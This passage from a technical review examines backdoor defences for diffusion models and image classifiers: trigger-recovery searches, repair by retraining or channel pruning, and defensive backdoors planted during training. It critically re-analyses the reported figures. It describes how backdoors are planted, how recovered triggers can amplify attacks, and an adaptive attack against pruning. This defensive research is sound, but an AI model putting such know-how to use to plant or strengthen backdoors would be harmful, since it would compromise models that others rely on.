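where k_t sets how much of the trigger enters at step t, and γ is TrojDiff's blending coefficient. With γ at its usual 0.6, this gives about 0.20 at the first step. The attacker chooses γ, so a defender who doesn't know it can't calculate λ_t. Planting a surrogate doesn't help, because the defender has to choose a γ for the surrogate too, and the measurement will reflect that choice.

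The formula also seems unlikely to describe TrojDiff's network at all. Truong and Le assume that the network's output contains part of the trigger, but TrojDiff trains the network to predict only the noise. PureDiffusion's refinement stage doesn't use a multiplier, so it may make up for a wrong one.

For VillanDiffusion, λ_t depends on the trigger's weight at each step, which the attacker adjusts to suit the intended sampler. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that introduces the trigger only during a chosen window of steps, so λ_t could be zero throughout the early steps that PureDiffusion searches.

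The surrogate measures λ_t for the attack that the defender used to plant it. The values carry over to a different trigger but not to a different attack, so the defender still has to guess the attack family or repeat the search for each one.

A defender who knows the noise schedule and correctly guesses the family and any settings, such as γ, can put them into the formula and skip the second backdoor. Truong and Le accept this in the 2025 paper. In their white-box setting, the defender has the model's weights and noise schedule and calculates λ_t directly. The defender needs the surrogate only in their gray-box setting.

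### Does the method work without the model's weights?

In Truong and Le's gray-box setting, the defender sees only the starting noise, the intermediate image at each step and the finished image, and has no access to the weights or the noise schedule. This might be the case with a model that runs on a company's servers. Truong and Le also assume that the defender can have the model fine-tuned on their own data.

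A fine-tuning service isn't enough to plant the surrogate, because it runs its own training code on the user's images. The defender would have to change the noising process, which requires knowing the noise schedule. Truong and Le write that existing attacks of this kind "assume prior knowledge of the noise schedule". A defender who knows the schedule can calculate λ_t and doesn't need the surrogate.

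He would also have trouble recovering the network's output, ε_θ. The intermediate images are x_t and x_{t−1}, but to compute ε_θ from them he also needs α_t and ᾱ_t. If the sampler adds fresh noise, he needs the noise it added at that step too.

The search is a bigger obstacle. Each update of τ requires gradients through as many as 50 passes of the network, which the defender can't compute without the weights. The defender could estimate the gradients by changing one value of τ at a time and rerunning the model, but with 3,072 values, a single update would take more than 3,000 runs. Truong and Le don't report trying this, and they don't report white-box and gray-box results separately.

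PureDiffusion as described is therefore a white-box method. It could work without direct access to the weights only if a service let the user change the training process and returned gradients.

### The 2024 results

Truong and Le first tested PureDiffusion on CIFAR-10 models they had attacked with BadDiffusion. They used ten trigger–target pairs, most with more complex triggers than the usual grey box. Two of the triggers were stop signs, 14 and 18 pixels wide, and the targets were pictures of a hat and a cat. In the table below, the first three columns of figures give the ASR of each trigger, and the last two give the distance between the recovered trigger and the attacker's.

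| Trigger and target | Attacker's trigger | Elijah's | PureDiffusion's | Distance, Elijah | Distance, PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop 14, Hat | 87.5% | 50% | 87.5% | 39.7 | 38.8 |
| Stop 18, Hat | 75% | 0% | 68.75% | 39.7 | 33.5 |
| Heart, Hat | 87.5% | 56.25% | 68.75% | 33.7 | 31.2 |
| Tree, Hat | 100% | 56.25% | 87.5% | 35.8 | 30.6 |
| Warning 1, Hat | 87.5% | 18.75% | 87.5% | 35.7 | 34.2 |
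| House, Hat | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 32.2 | 27.6 |
| Tree, Cat | 100% | 25% | 100% | 41.9 | 34.0 |
| House, Cat | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28.9 | 26.9 |
| Warning 1, Cat | 62.5% | 93.75% | 100% | 29.9 | 31.7 |
| Warning 2, Cat | 87.5% | 12.5% | 87.5% | 34.4 | 31.6 |

Every ASR is a multiple of 1/16 (6.25%), which suggests that Truong and Le generated 16 images for each result. Their description of the measure mentions 100 images, but only as an example. With 16 images, PureDiffusion's 68.75% for the larger stop sign would mean 11 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 86%. The interval for Elijah's 0% would be 0% to about 19%. PureDiffusion is clearly better on this pair, but its true success rate could be below 50%.

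The intervals for the two methods also do not overlap for Warning 1 with the hat, the tree with the cat, and Warning 2 with the cat. They overlap for the other six pairs. With the heart, for example, PureDiffusion had 11 successes and Elijah had 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Across the ten pairs, with 16 images each, PureDiffusion's triggers produced the target 142 times out of 160, compared with 80 for Elijah's. The attacker's own triggers also produced it 142 times, so PureDiffusion's worked as well as the originals on average, and in one case noticeably better.

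PureDiffusion's triggers didn't look much like the originals, however. Their average distance from the attacker's trigger was 32.0, compared with 35.2 for Elijah's. Spread evenly over the image, a distance of 32.0 is an error of nearly 0.6 per value, on a scale from −1 to 1. Truong and Le write that PureDiffusion's triggers were closer to the originals than Elijah's in every test case, but in their own table, Elijah's trigger was closer for Warning 1 with the cat. PureDiffusion's trigger still had the higher ASR in that case.

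### The 2025 results

The extended paper adds TERD to the comparison and tests score-based models as well as DDPMs. Some of its ASRs, such as 99.92%, are possible only with more than a thousand images, so sampling error should be much smaller than in 2024. The ASRs of the recovered triggers, in per cent, were:

| Trigger and target | DDPM: Elijah | DDPM: TERD | DDPM: PureDiffusion | Score-based: Elijah | Score-based: TERD | Score-based: PureDiffusion |
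|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop 14, Hat | 28.4 | 0 | 91.3 | 41.9 | 67.5 | 99.7 |
| Stop 18, Hat | 0 | 0 | 69.4 | 56.4 | 45.8 | 99.1 |
| Tree, Hat | 50.7 | 0 | 88.8 | 58.8 | 46.9 | 98.2 |
| Warning 1, Hat | 78.4 | 0 | 89.2 | 72.6 | 8.7 | 92.5 |
| House, Hat | 92.5 | 96.4 | 98.8 | 88.9 | 92.9 | 99.3 |
| House, Cat | 91.2 | 93.7 | 99.9 | 90.1 | 96.8 | 98.7 |
| Warning 1, Cat | 95.5 | 97.2 | 99.2 | 56.8 | 43.0 | 77.8 |
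| Warning 2, Cat | 12.0 | 0 | 78.9 | 0 | 0 | 56.2 |

PureDiffusion had the highest ASR for every pair on both types of model, and the smallest distance from the attacker's trigger. On DDPMs its average ASR was 89%, compared with 56% for Elijah and 36% for TERD. On score-based models the averages were 90%, 58% and 50%.

All three methods recovered the house easily, so an evaluation that used only easy triggers would show little difference between them. Truong and Le can't explain why some triggers are harder to recover than others. The difficulty also depends on the model. On DDPMs, PureDiffusion had its worst result with the larger stop sign, but on score-based models its ASR with that trigger was 99%.

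In their 2025 paper, Truong and Le lengthened the search from 10 steps to 50 and added the refinement stage. The recovered triggers came much closer to the originals. For Warning 1 with the cat, the distance fell from 31.7 to 12.8. The ASR didn't improve in the same way. For the larger stop sign, it was 68.75% in 2024 and 69.35% in 2025.

The baseline results are less stable than a single table shows. Elijah's ASR for Warning 1 with the hat rose from 18.75% in the first paper to 78.43% in the second. The first figure represents three successes out of 16, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 43%, so the small sample can't explain the change. The search may have started from a different random pattern, or Truong and Le may have trained the attacked model again. Neither paper reports how much the results vary across repeated searches.

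TERD's zeros on DDPMs also need an explanation. One of them is for the 14-pixel stop sign, a trigger from the original BadDiffusion experiments. In that case, the distance between TERD's trigger and the attacker's was 40.3. Elsewhere in the paper, Truong and Le count the small stop sign among the standard triggers, for which TERD's average distance under BadDiffusion is only 18.3. A difference in poisoning rate could explain the discrepancy, but they don't give the rate used for the table.

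Their similarity scores are also puzzling. As with Elijah's uniformity score, a lower value means more similar images. For the larger stop sign on a DDPM, PureDiffusion's score was 0.00082, although about 30% of the images failed to match the target. If those had been unrelated pictures, the score should have been hundreds of times higher, as it was in several of Elijah's failed searches. Most of them may have been near-copies of the target that just missed the threshold for success, but the paper doesn't state that threshold. If so, the ASR understates how well the trigger works.

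### What each stage contributes, and how long it takes

Truong and Le also ran each stage of the search on its own:

| Search | ASR | Distance from the attacker's trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step search with λ_t only | 92.75% | 29.82 |
| Denoising-consistency loss only | 72.89% | 19.33 |
| Both, in that order | 93.12% | 18.26 |

The multi-step search accounts for almost all of the ASR. Adding the refinement raised ASR by less than half a percentage point but cut the distance by 39%. The refinement matters more for a detector that examines the trigger than for one that examines the generated images.

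In a separate test, they varied the number of steps in the search. The ASR rose significantly with more steps, and so did the running time. This fits the explanation that PureDiffusion benefits mainly from checking more steps, since the multiplier hardly changes over that range.

With 50 steps, they report a running time of about 40 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card and an ASR above 80%. That time looks short for the full search. By their formula, 530 rounds averaging 25 steps each need 13,250 passes through the network. To finish in 40 seconds, the program would have to run more than 300 passes per second as well as computing gradients. The first stage alone needs about 750 passes, so the 40 seconds may cover only that stage.

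Their formula for the computation required also leaves out planting the surrogate, which is likely to take much longer than the search. *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026), a later paper on attacks, reports that planting a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model with 50 epochs of fine-tuning took roughly two hours on a different graphics card. A surrogate might need less training, but neither PureDiffusion paper tests how well the copy has to learn s before the measurements are accurate. If the copy has only partly learned it, the measured λ_t will probably be too low. A defender who can use the formula for λ_t avoids both the extra training time and this source of error.

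### From a recovered trigger to a verdict

The 2024 paper suggests detecting backdoored models by setting a threshold on the similarity of the generated images, as Elijah does, but doesn't test this on a set of clean and backdoored models.

The 2025 paper combines two checks. In the first, the defender treats the model as backdoored if images generated from ordinary noise differ from one another at least five times as much as images generated with τ. Like Elijah's uniformity score, this check can miss an attack with several targets. The second check is TERD's test of how far τ is from ordinary noise, which can miss a trigger designed to resemble noise.

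A positive result on either check is enough to classify the model as backdoored. One check can therefore catch a backdoor that the other misses, but a false alarm on either misclassifies a clean model. Both checks depend on the search first finding a useful pattern. In 2026, Truong and Le reported that PureDiffusion detected none of the models backdoored with TooBad.

The 2024 paper describes removal as a third stage, but neither PureDiffusion paper tests it. A user who wants to keep a backdoored model has to pass τ to another method, such as the retraining step in Elijah.

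## How is the backdoor removed once a trigger is recovered?

Elijah's third stage uses the recovered trigger τ to repair the model, so the user doesn't have to discard it and lose everything useful it has learned. An and colleagues add τ to noise and train the model on the result, much as the attacker did with δ, but they train it to respond as though the trigger weren't there.

### Elijah's three losses

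The simplest loss for this purpose is

E||M_θ(ε + τ) − M_θ(ε)||

where M_θ is the network under repair and ε is plain noise. The loss is zero when τ makes no difference to the output. An and colleagues compute it only at the first denoising step, T, as in their search for τ.

On its own, this loss could damage ordinary images, because training can lower it by changing either of the two outputs it compares. Suppose that at one pixel the average output is 0.4 with τ and 0 without it. The intended repair moves the first output to 0, which reduces the loss to zero. Moving the second output to 0.4 also reduces the loss to zero, but the model then treats all noise as though it contained the trigger.

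To prevent this, An and colleagues copy the model before the repair and freeze the copy's weights. With M_f for the copy, the loss becomes

L_rb = E||M_θ(ε + τ) − M_f(ε)||

The copy has the backdoor too, but it only ever receives plain noise, for which its outputs are good. A second loss keeps the repaired model's response to plain noise where it was:

L_mc = E||M_θ(ε) − M_f(ε)||

In a test on a model attacked with BadDiffusion, training with these two losses disabled the attacker's trigger within 20 updates. But when An and colleagues ran their search again on the repaired model, they found another trigger that still produced the target.

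One possible reason is that both losses act only on step T. With the usual 1,000-step DDPM schedule, the sampler subtracts only 0.02 times the network's output at that step. If the output contains half of the trigger, the step removes 1% of the trigger, so correcting only this step would hardly change the finished image. The repair must work mainly through side effects on later steps, which use the same weights, and neither loss ensures that they remove the whole backdoor.

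Longer training might finish the job, but An and colleagues warn that many more updates could seriously harm ordinary images. They therefore add the standard training loss for diffusion models, L_dm, which covers all steps and keeps ordinary images good while the repair continues. The full loss is

L = L_rb + L_mc + L_dm, where L_dm = E||ε − M_θ(x_t, t)||²

The last term needs images. The defender can use 10% of the original training data, or have the backdoored model generate the same number of images from plain noise. A classifier can't produce its own clean data in this way. In tests on three trigger–target pairs, the ASR fell equally fast with real and generated images, and the FID changed similarly. A defender can therefore find the trigger and remove the backdoor without any real images.

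### What the repair achieved

An and colleagues report each result as a relative change from the backdoored model:

| Attack and model | ASR | Structural similarity to the target | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, DDPM, CIFAR-10 | −100% | −99% | 0% |
| BadDiffusion, DDPM, CelebA-HQ | −100% | −100% | +10% |
| TrojDiff, DDPM, CIFAR-10 | −100% | −96% | +4% |
| TrojDiff, DDIM sampler, CIFAR-10 | −100% | −96% | +3% |
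| VillanDiffusion, score-based model, CIFAR-10 | −96% | −90% | +17% |
| VillanDiffusion, latent diffusion model, CelebA-HQ | −100% | −99% | −31% |
| VillanDiffusion, average of 11 fast samplers, CIFAR-10 | −100% | −100% | +17% |

The average ASR fell by 99% and the average FID rose by 3%. The average FID rise is 8.5% without the latent diffusion model, whose images improved. An and colleagues suggest that some of the models with larger FID increases are more sensitive to training on a small dataset.

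The repair also worked at all the trigger sizes and poisoning rates used to test detection, reducing the ASR by 100% every time. The change in FID ranged from an 11% improvement to a 20% deterioration. The repair also removed a backdoor from a model that fills in missing parts of pictures, with almost no loss of ability.

The ASR and the structural similarity show that a repaired model no longer produces the target from triggered noise, but none of these measures assesses the quality of the images it produces instead. This gap matters little to a user who never enters the trigger, but a service whose customers can supply their own noise might still return broken images.

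### Fine-tuning, clipping and switching off neurons

A simpler repair that doesn't need τ is to fine-tune the model on clean images. An and colleagues tried this with 10% of the training data, and the ASR stayed close to 100%, while Elijah's repair brought it to zero within five epochs. The same thing happened with three trigger–target pairs. The failure of clean fine-tuning is understandable, since clean training examples never contain triggered noise, so the loss doesn't penalise the model for responding to it. A much larger dataset or a much longer run might still work.

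Clipping doesn't need τ either, but it changes only the sampler, so anyone who runs the same weights without it gets the backdoor back.

A third approach, adversarial neuron pruning, comes from work on classifiers. It disturbs a network's neurons to find the ones that most easily bring out the hidden behaviour, then switches them off. According to *Diff-Cleanse*, existing pruning defences such as this one mostly act on the deep layers and set weights to zero without changing the network's structure. In its experiments with pruning only the deep layers of diffusion models, the best amount to prune varied widely between attacks. Backdoors also tended to return after fine-tuning, perhaps because further training can give a zeroed weight a new value.

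In one example, zeroing the channels that respond to the trigger altered the backdoor but didn't remove it, and the target image now appeared even when the input was plain noise. The paper gives no separate results for adversarial neuron pruning, so this example is only indirect evidence against that method.

### Pruning the channels that respond to the trigger

Diff-Cleanse removes whole channels, the parallel feature maps that make up each layer, so later training can't revive them. It uses τ to choose which ones. For each channel i, the program computes an importance score

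I_i = Σ_k |θ_ik · ∂L/∂θ_ik|

where θ_ik are the channel's weights and L is the training loss. Each term estimates how much the loss would change if that weight were zero. A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 3, for example, contributes 0.6.

The program computes the score twice, once on normally noised images and once on images noised with τ mixed in. It then removes the channels whose second score exceeds the first by the most, because these matter for the backdoor but not much for ordinary images. The defender doesn't know how the attacker scheduled the trigger, so the method assumes that the trigger's weight rises linearly from almost zero to 1. The main experiments use only the 50 noisiest steps, and tests with other cut-offs gave similar results.

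After pruning, the defender fine-tunes the model for 40 epochs on 3,000 to 6,000 images that the model generated. The defender adds a term to the standard loss that keeps the pruned model's outputs close to the unpruned model's on clean inputs. This term plays the same role as Elijah's frozen copy. In one comparison on CIFAR-10 models attacked with BadDiffusion, it reduced the rise in FID from 5.8 to 4.0 without changing the ASR.

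*Diff-Cleanse* compares the method with Diff-Pruning, a compression technique that removes the channels least important for ordinary images and makes no use of τ:

| Attack | Change in ASR, both methods | Rise in FID, Diff-Cleanse | Rise in FID, Diff-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | −1.00 | 3.1 to 3.5 | 8.0 to 8.4 |
| VillanDiffusion | −0.93 to −0.96 | 2.8 to 4.0 | 4.4 to 7.9 |
| TrojDiff | −0.78 to −1.00 | 2.8 to 4.1 | 5.5 to 8.5 |

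Diff-Cleanse had to remove 1% to 2% of the channels, while Diff-Pruning had to remove 5% to 13%. Pruning took about a minute and fine-tuning about 40 minutes on a V100 graphics card, compared with 18 to 51 hours to train the attacked models.

The weakest result, −0.78 for TrojDiff on face images, could still be close to complete removal if the figures are absolute changes in ASR. The classifier that judged these images was only about 80% accurate on real ones, so the ASR may have started well below 100%.

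Choosing the amount of pruning is more of a problem. The experimenters used the smallest amount that removed the backdoor from each type of model, and they measured ASR with the attacker's real trigger. If they also used that trigger to choose the amount, they had information that a real defender lacks. The defender could check the result only with τ, and might stop pruning too early.

It's also hard to tell whether Diff-Cleanse repairs models better than Elijah. *Diff-Cleanse* claims in its abstract that earlier work fails to reliably purify models, but its experiments compare only the two methods' triggers and detection accuracy. The two papers also report increases in FID differently. The increases in the table above must be in FID points, since relative increases of that size would mean that image quality had collapsed. For a model that starts with an FID of 10, an increase of 3.5 points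 is 35%, about twice Elijah's worst result. On these figures, Elijah harms image quality less, but the models and the number of test images differ.

The paper also describes an adaptive attack, which trains the model to give similar outputs for clean and triggered noise so that the channels responsible for the backdoor stand out less. At the two milder settings, Diff-Cleanse still removed the backdoor, but FID rose by 3.0 and 3.8 points. At the strongest setting, the attack ruined the model's ordinary images. The test covered only the grey box as trigger and the hat as target.

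### Repair from one suspicious prompt

*Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to repair text-to-image models without recovering the trigger, which in these models is a word or phrase in the prompt. The defender starts with one prompt that a detector has flagged. The detector looks for abnormal jumps in the network's noise prediction between consecutive denoising steps, so it also shows at which steps the backdoor acts.

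A language model then writes 100 longer prompts, each of which contains the flagged prompt word for word. The trigger is therefore in all of them, although the defender doesn't know which words it consists of. For each prompt c, a clean reference model and the suspect model both generate an image. The program adds noise to the two images, giving x_ref,t and x_poison,t, and trains the suspect model with the loss

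||ε_θ(x_ref,t, t, c) − ε||² + 0.1 · cos(ε_θ(x_ref,t, t, c), ε_θ(x_poison,t, t, c))

The first term teaches the model to restore the clean image even though the prompt contains the trigger. The second lowers the cosine similarity between the model's predictions for the two images, which disrupts how the model reaches the target. So this method trains on the trigger, as Elijah does, but doesn't need to identify it.

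Wang and colleagues train only on the part of denoising where the detector finds anomalies, which is the first 20% for attacks that add a patch to the image and the first 60% for attacks that replace an object. The repair takes 50 updates, or about three minutes on an A100.

They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used image generator, with four attacks. The average ASR fell from 84.9% to 1.5%. The average FID on clean prompts barely moved, from 42.9 to 42.4, but this hides large changes in both directions. The FID rose by 11%, 13% and 22% for three of the attacks and fell by 36% for the fourth. In most cases, then, the repair did cost some quality. (Their FID compares the images with those of a clean model, not with photographs.)

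Both terms of the loss contributed, as did the choice of steps. The average ASR was still 39.2% with only the first term, and 29.7% with both terms but training spread over all steps. On the one attack where the all-steps version ran for longer, it took 200 updates to bring the ASR down to 0.3%, and its clean FID was then 50.6, compared with 46.6 for the targeted version.

The clean reference model can be older and weaker than the model being repaired, so a user who has one may still prefer repairing the backdoored model to switching. Wang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to repair SDXL, a larger successor, and brought the ASR to 5.5% or less for all four attacks. A company that has fine-tuned its own model can keep most of its fine-tuning. The method needs a prompt that contains the trigger, whereas Elijah needs only the model. The removal tests cover only text-to-image attacks,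 so the results can't be ranked against Elijah's or Diff-Cleanse's.

### What if the recovered trigger is not the attacker's?

Elijah and Diff-Cleanse both work with the recovered trigger τ, but the attacker will use the actual trigger δ. In the 2024 tests of *PureDiffusion*, the distance between the two ranged from 27 to 39. For comparison, a 32-by-32 colour image in which every value is 1 or −1 has a length of sqrt(3072), or about 55.

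For the 14-pixel stop sign, the distance between τ and the attacker's trigger was 38.8. If that trigger is zero outside the sign, its norm is at most sqrt(588), or about 24, so an all-zero pattern would have been closer to it than τ was. Yet τ produced the target as often as the attacker's trigger did.

The model may produce the target through a single mechanism that many patterns can activate. *Diff-Cleanse* describes these patterns as a "trigger space" that the attacker creates by inserting the backdoor. If the patterns share a mechanism, training the model to ignore one strong trigger should disable the others too, including δ.

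But the model might instead learn to ignore only τ. A simple linear model shows how this could happen. Suppose that the network's response to a pattern v is Jv, where J is a matrix. The smallest change to J that cancels the response to τ is

ΔJ = −(Jτ)τᵀ / ||τ||²

and it changes the response to δ by

ΔJ δ = −(τ · δ / ||τ||²) Jτ

The effect on δ therefore depends on how much the two patterns overlap. If τ has a length of 32, δ has a length of 12 and the distance between them is 32, then τ · δ is 72 and the fraction is 72/1,024, or 7%. The repair would leave the response to δ almost intact. A real network is far from linear, so only experiments can show which account is more accurate.

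An and colleagues' results favour the first account. Their recovered triggers usually differed from the attacker's, but the repair still cut the ASR by 96% to 100%. (They define ASR by "the trigger input", which seems to mean the attacker's trigger.) The repair may not need a strong τ. When *Diff-Cleanse* tested Elijah's search on CIFAR-10 models attacked with VillanDiffusion, the recovered triggers produced the target only 9% of the time, yet An and colleagues report complete removal for the same kind of attack. If their triggers were equally weak, training on a poor substitute for the attacker's trigger was enough to remove the backdoor. However, the two papers used different models, and neither measured both the strength of τ and the success of Elijah's repair.

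*Diff-Cleanse* tests this more directly, though for pruning rather than retraining, by comparing repairs based on recovered triggers of varying effectiveness. Even when τ was poor at activating the backdoor, the ASR of the attacker's real trigger fell to nearly zero. This depended on which channels were pruned before fine-tuning, because Diff-Pruning removed 2% of channels and left the backdoor largely intact. A weak τ therefore still seems to identify many of the channels that δ uses.

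The evidence for the second account comes from An and colleagues' test without clean data. Training on the recovered trigger τ disabled the attacker's trigger δ, but a new search found a third trigger that worked. The backdoor was still there, and measuring the ASR with δ alone would have missed it. An and colleagues responded by adding the standard training loss, but they don't report searching again after a repair with the full loss. Their near-zero ASRs show only that δ no longer works. Another trigger might still work, and anyone with the repaired weights could search for one.

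It is also unclear whether removal works when the trigger is hard to recover. In the *PureDiffusion* tests, Elijah's τ for the larger stop sign never produced the target, and no one has reported whether training on such a pattern disables δ. Neither PureDiffusion paper tests its stronger triggers in a repair. A useful experiment would repair copies of the same model with Elijah's τ, PureDiffusion's τ, δ itself and a random pattern of the same length, then measure the ASR of δ on each copy and search each one for new triggers. If the random pattern worked nearly as well as the others, the quality of τ would hardly matter for removal, and PureDiffusion's advantage would be mainly in detection.

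### The same search can strengthen an attack

A recovered trigger that works better than the original is also useful to the attacker. *PureDiffusion* pointed this out in 2024, but its evidence was weak. In eight of the ten trigger–target pairs, the recovered trigger τ produced images that resembled one another more closely than those from the attacker's trigger, but it had a higher attack success rate (ASR) in only one.

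In 2025, Truong and Le presented this as a second purpose of the framework. They report that it raises the attack success rate of existing attacks to nearly 100% and cuts training time by up to a factor of 20. They also argue that people are less likely to notice the optimised trigger because its shape is altered.

For the original attacker, this mostly saves time. He controls the training, knows both the trigger and the target, and can already make a backdoor reliable by poisoning more of the data or training for longer. The time saved would matter most to someone who wants to plant backdoors in many models or in a large one.

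Trigger inversion is more useful to outsiders than to the attacker, who already knows the trigger. It may let anyone who has the model's weights find a working trigger and use the backdoor, which otherwise only the attacker could do. This applies to Elijah, TERD and Diff-Cleanse as well as PureDiffusion, and no version of trigger inversion could avoid it, because a working trigger is what the defender is looking for.

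There is still good reason to publish these searches, because users can't tell from a model's ordinary images whether it has a backdoor, and attackers don't need the searches to plant one. There is less reason to publish a developed method of amplification, because it doesn't help users detect or remove a backdoor. Its main defensive use is to test whether a defence that works on an attacker's first, unoptimised trigger still works after the attacker improves it. Researchers could run that test and warn others about the effect without releasing a ready-made tool for attackers.

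## Can defensive backdoors protect training on poisoned data?

Elijah and the other repairs start with a finished model. A developer who trains a model on images that someone else collected can defend it earlier, during training. This developer controls the training program and can add examples, but doesn't know which examples an attacker has altered, or what the trigger and target are. Two defences train a defensive backdoor into the model, with a trigger that overrides the attacker's. Others deliberately let a model, or part of one, learn the attacker's backdoor, and use that model or part to keep the backdoor out of the final model.

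Most of this work concerns image classifiers, so this example uses CIFAR-10, which numbers its ten classes from 0 to 9 (airplane is 0, automobile is 1, cat is 3, deer is 4 and truck is 9). Suppose an attacker pastes a white square onto 5% of the training images and labels them all "airplane". A model trained normally on this data still recognises clean cats but classifies a cat with a white square as an airplane.

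### Non-Adversarial Backdoor

Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023), in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, plant the defensive backdoor by editing the data before training. Their method, Non-Adversarial Backdoor (NAB), has four steps:

1. A detector picks out a small set of suspicious images, usually 5% of the data. One such detector looks for images that a model learns unusually fast, because a white square is easier to learn than the shape of an airplane.
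2. A second program guesses the true label of each suspect from the picture.
3. If the guess differs from the given label, the developer replaces the label with the guess and adds a "stamp", a black square two pixels wide in the upper left corner. If the two labels agree, the image stays as it is.
4. After ordinary training, the developer stamps every image that the model receives.

In the example, the detector flags an image of a cat with a white square and the label "airplane". The second program predicts "cat", so the image gets a stamp and the label "cat". The model learns from many such images that a white square means "airplane" unless there is also a stamp, in which case the label depends on the rest of the image. It then labels a new image of a cat with a white square "cat", because the developer has stamped it. The stamp should have little effect on a clean image of a cat, since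 in training it mostly appeared with the white square.

With a defensive backdoor, the detector can miss some of the poisoned images. If a developer only deletes the suspected images, the detector has to find nearly all the poisoned ones, because the few that remain can be enough to plant the backdoor.

Liu and colleagues tested NAB with a poisoning rate of 10% for most attacks. The averages were:

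| Data and network | No defence: accuracy / ASR | NAB: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, five attacks | 94.0% / 99.5% | 92.4% / 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, five attacks | 94.1% / 97.6% | 93.0% / 0.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), three attacks | 64.4% / 99.6% | 62.8% / 0.9% |

Accuracy here refers to clean images. A low ASR means only that triggered images are no longer classified as airplanes. On CIFAR-10, NAB labelled an average of 73% of triggered images correctly, compared with 82% and 87% for two older defences. The model learns to give stamped images the guessed labels, many of which are wrong.

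A simple filter makes up for this. The model classifies each image with and without the stamp, and the developer rejects the image if the two answers differ. The model classifies the cat with a white square as an airplane without the stamp and as a cat with it, so the filter rejects the image. On average, the filter rejected 94% of triggered images and 3.4% of clean ones. It either rejected or correctly classified more than 99% of the triggered images.

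NAB depends on its detector. The developer has to decide how many images to flag without knowing how many are poisoned, and the result can be poor if the guess is far too low. For an attack called Dynamic, which gives each image its own trigger, the ASRs after NAB were:

| Share of data flagged | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 29.0% | 53.7% | 82.2% |
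| 5% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Flagging 5% of the data was enough for the defence to work even when 20% was poisoned. Flagging too much lowers accuracy on clean images. With 10% flagged and only 1% poisoned, it fell from 94.7% to 90.7%, because the developer had stamped and relabelled many clean images.

None of the attacks in the main experiments was designed with knowledge of NAB. An obvious way to design one would be to make the poisoned images hard to detect. WaNet, an attack that warps images slightly, already does this to some extent, because it also warps some images without changing their labels, which confuses detectors. NAB still reduced WaNet's ASR to 0.7%, but accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points, more than for most of the other attacks.

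Liu and colleagues also tried a version of NAB without the detector. The developer plants their own attack, defends against it with NAB and hopes that the stamp will also suppress attacks they don't know about. In a limited test where the developer knew the target class, this weakened two other attacks but did not stop them.

### Proactive Defensive Backdoor

Wei, Zha and Wu (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*, dispense with detection altogether. Their method, PDB, needs a set of images that the developer knows to be clean, 10% as large as the training set in most tests. The developer adds a defensive trigger to each of these images and moves its label up by one:

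h(y) = (y + 1) mod K

where K is the number of classes and "mod K" means that the last class wraps round to the first. A clean cat (3) with the defensive trigger therefore gets the label "deer" (4), and a truck (9) gets the label "airplane" (0).

The model trains on the original data, poison included, and on these extra examples. At test time, the developer adds the defensive trigger to every image and moves the model's answer back down by one. With d for the defensive trigger and f for the model, the final answer is

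h⁻¹(f(x + d)), where h⁻¹(y) = (y − 1) mod K

So a cat image with a white square also receives the defensive trigger. If the defensive trigger overrides the white square, the model outputs "deer", which the developer interprets as "cat".

Shifting the labels probably helps the defensive trigger override the attacker's trigger. If the extra examples kept their true labels, the model could classify them correctly while ignoring the defensive trigger, which would then have no effect. With shifted labels, the model has to recognise the defensive trigger to predict the labels correctly.

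The original data contains no images with both triggers, so the model never learns directly which one should win. Wei and colleagues tip the balance by making the defensive backdoor stronger. Its trigger is a patch 7 pixels wide, and each defensive example appears five times per pass through the data, along with a noisy copy:

L = Σ_original CE(f(x), y) + Σ_defensive [CE(f(x + d), h(y)) + CE(f(x + d + 0.1ε), h(y))]

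CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and ε is random noise. With 50,000 training images and 5% poisoning, each training pass includes 2,500 poisoned examples and 25,000 defensive ones, not counting the noisy copies. The extra examples roughly double the training time on CIFAR-10, from 919 to 1,853 seconds.

The patch also has a colour value of 2, while ordinary images only have values from 0 to 1. A search for triggers within that range can't find the patch. An attacker with the model's weights could search outside it, but even they couldn't put the patch in an ordinary image file.

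Wei and colleagues compared PDB with NAB at a poisoning rate of 5%:

| Data and network | No defence: accuracy / ASR | NAB: accuracy / ASR | PDB: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18, seven attacks | 92.9% / 95.0% | 86.6% / 11.7% | 91.4% / 0.7% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs), PreAct-ResNet18, six attacks | 98.1% / 91.5% | 88.3% / 37.8% | 97.2% / 0.01% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ViT-B-16, six attacks | 71.1% / 99.6% | 31.0% / 99.3% | 73.0% / 0.00% |

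PDB's average accuracy on Tiny ImageNet is higher than with no defence only because two of the attacks damaged the undefended models. Under the other four attacks, PDB lowered accuracy by between 2 and 3.3 percentage points.

NAB did much worse here than in its own paper, at least partly because of the parts Wei and colleagues gave it. They used the detector from one older defence, ABL, and the relabelling method from another, DBD. On Tiny ImageNet, ABL on its own left the ASR at 98.5%, and they had excluded DBD from that test because they couldn't get satisfactory results with it. NAB's results here show how badly it can fail with unsuitable parts, but they are weaker evidence against the stamp itself.

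### Does a low ASR mean that PDB gives the right answer?

PDB's ASR may overstate how well the defense works because of how PDB decodes its answers. Suppose the defensive trigger fails completely, and the model still answers "airplane" (0) for a cat with a white square. Decoding moves 0 down by one to 9, so the final answer is "truck". This is wrong, but it isn't the attacker's target, so the attack counts as a failure.

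The reported ASRs almost certainly refer to these decoded answers. When PDB works perfectly, the model answers "airplane" for every truck, and trucks make up about a tenth of the test images. An ASR based on the undecoded answers would therefore be unlikely to fall below 10%, but the reported figures on CIFAR-10 are mostly below 1%.

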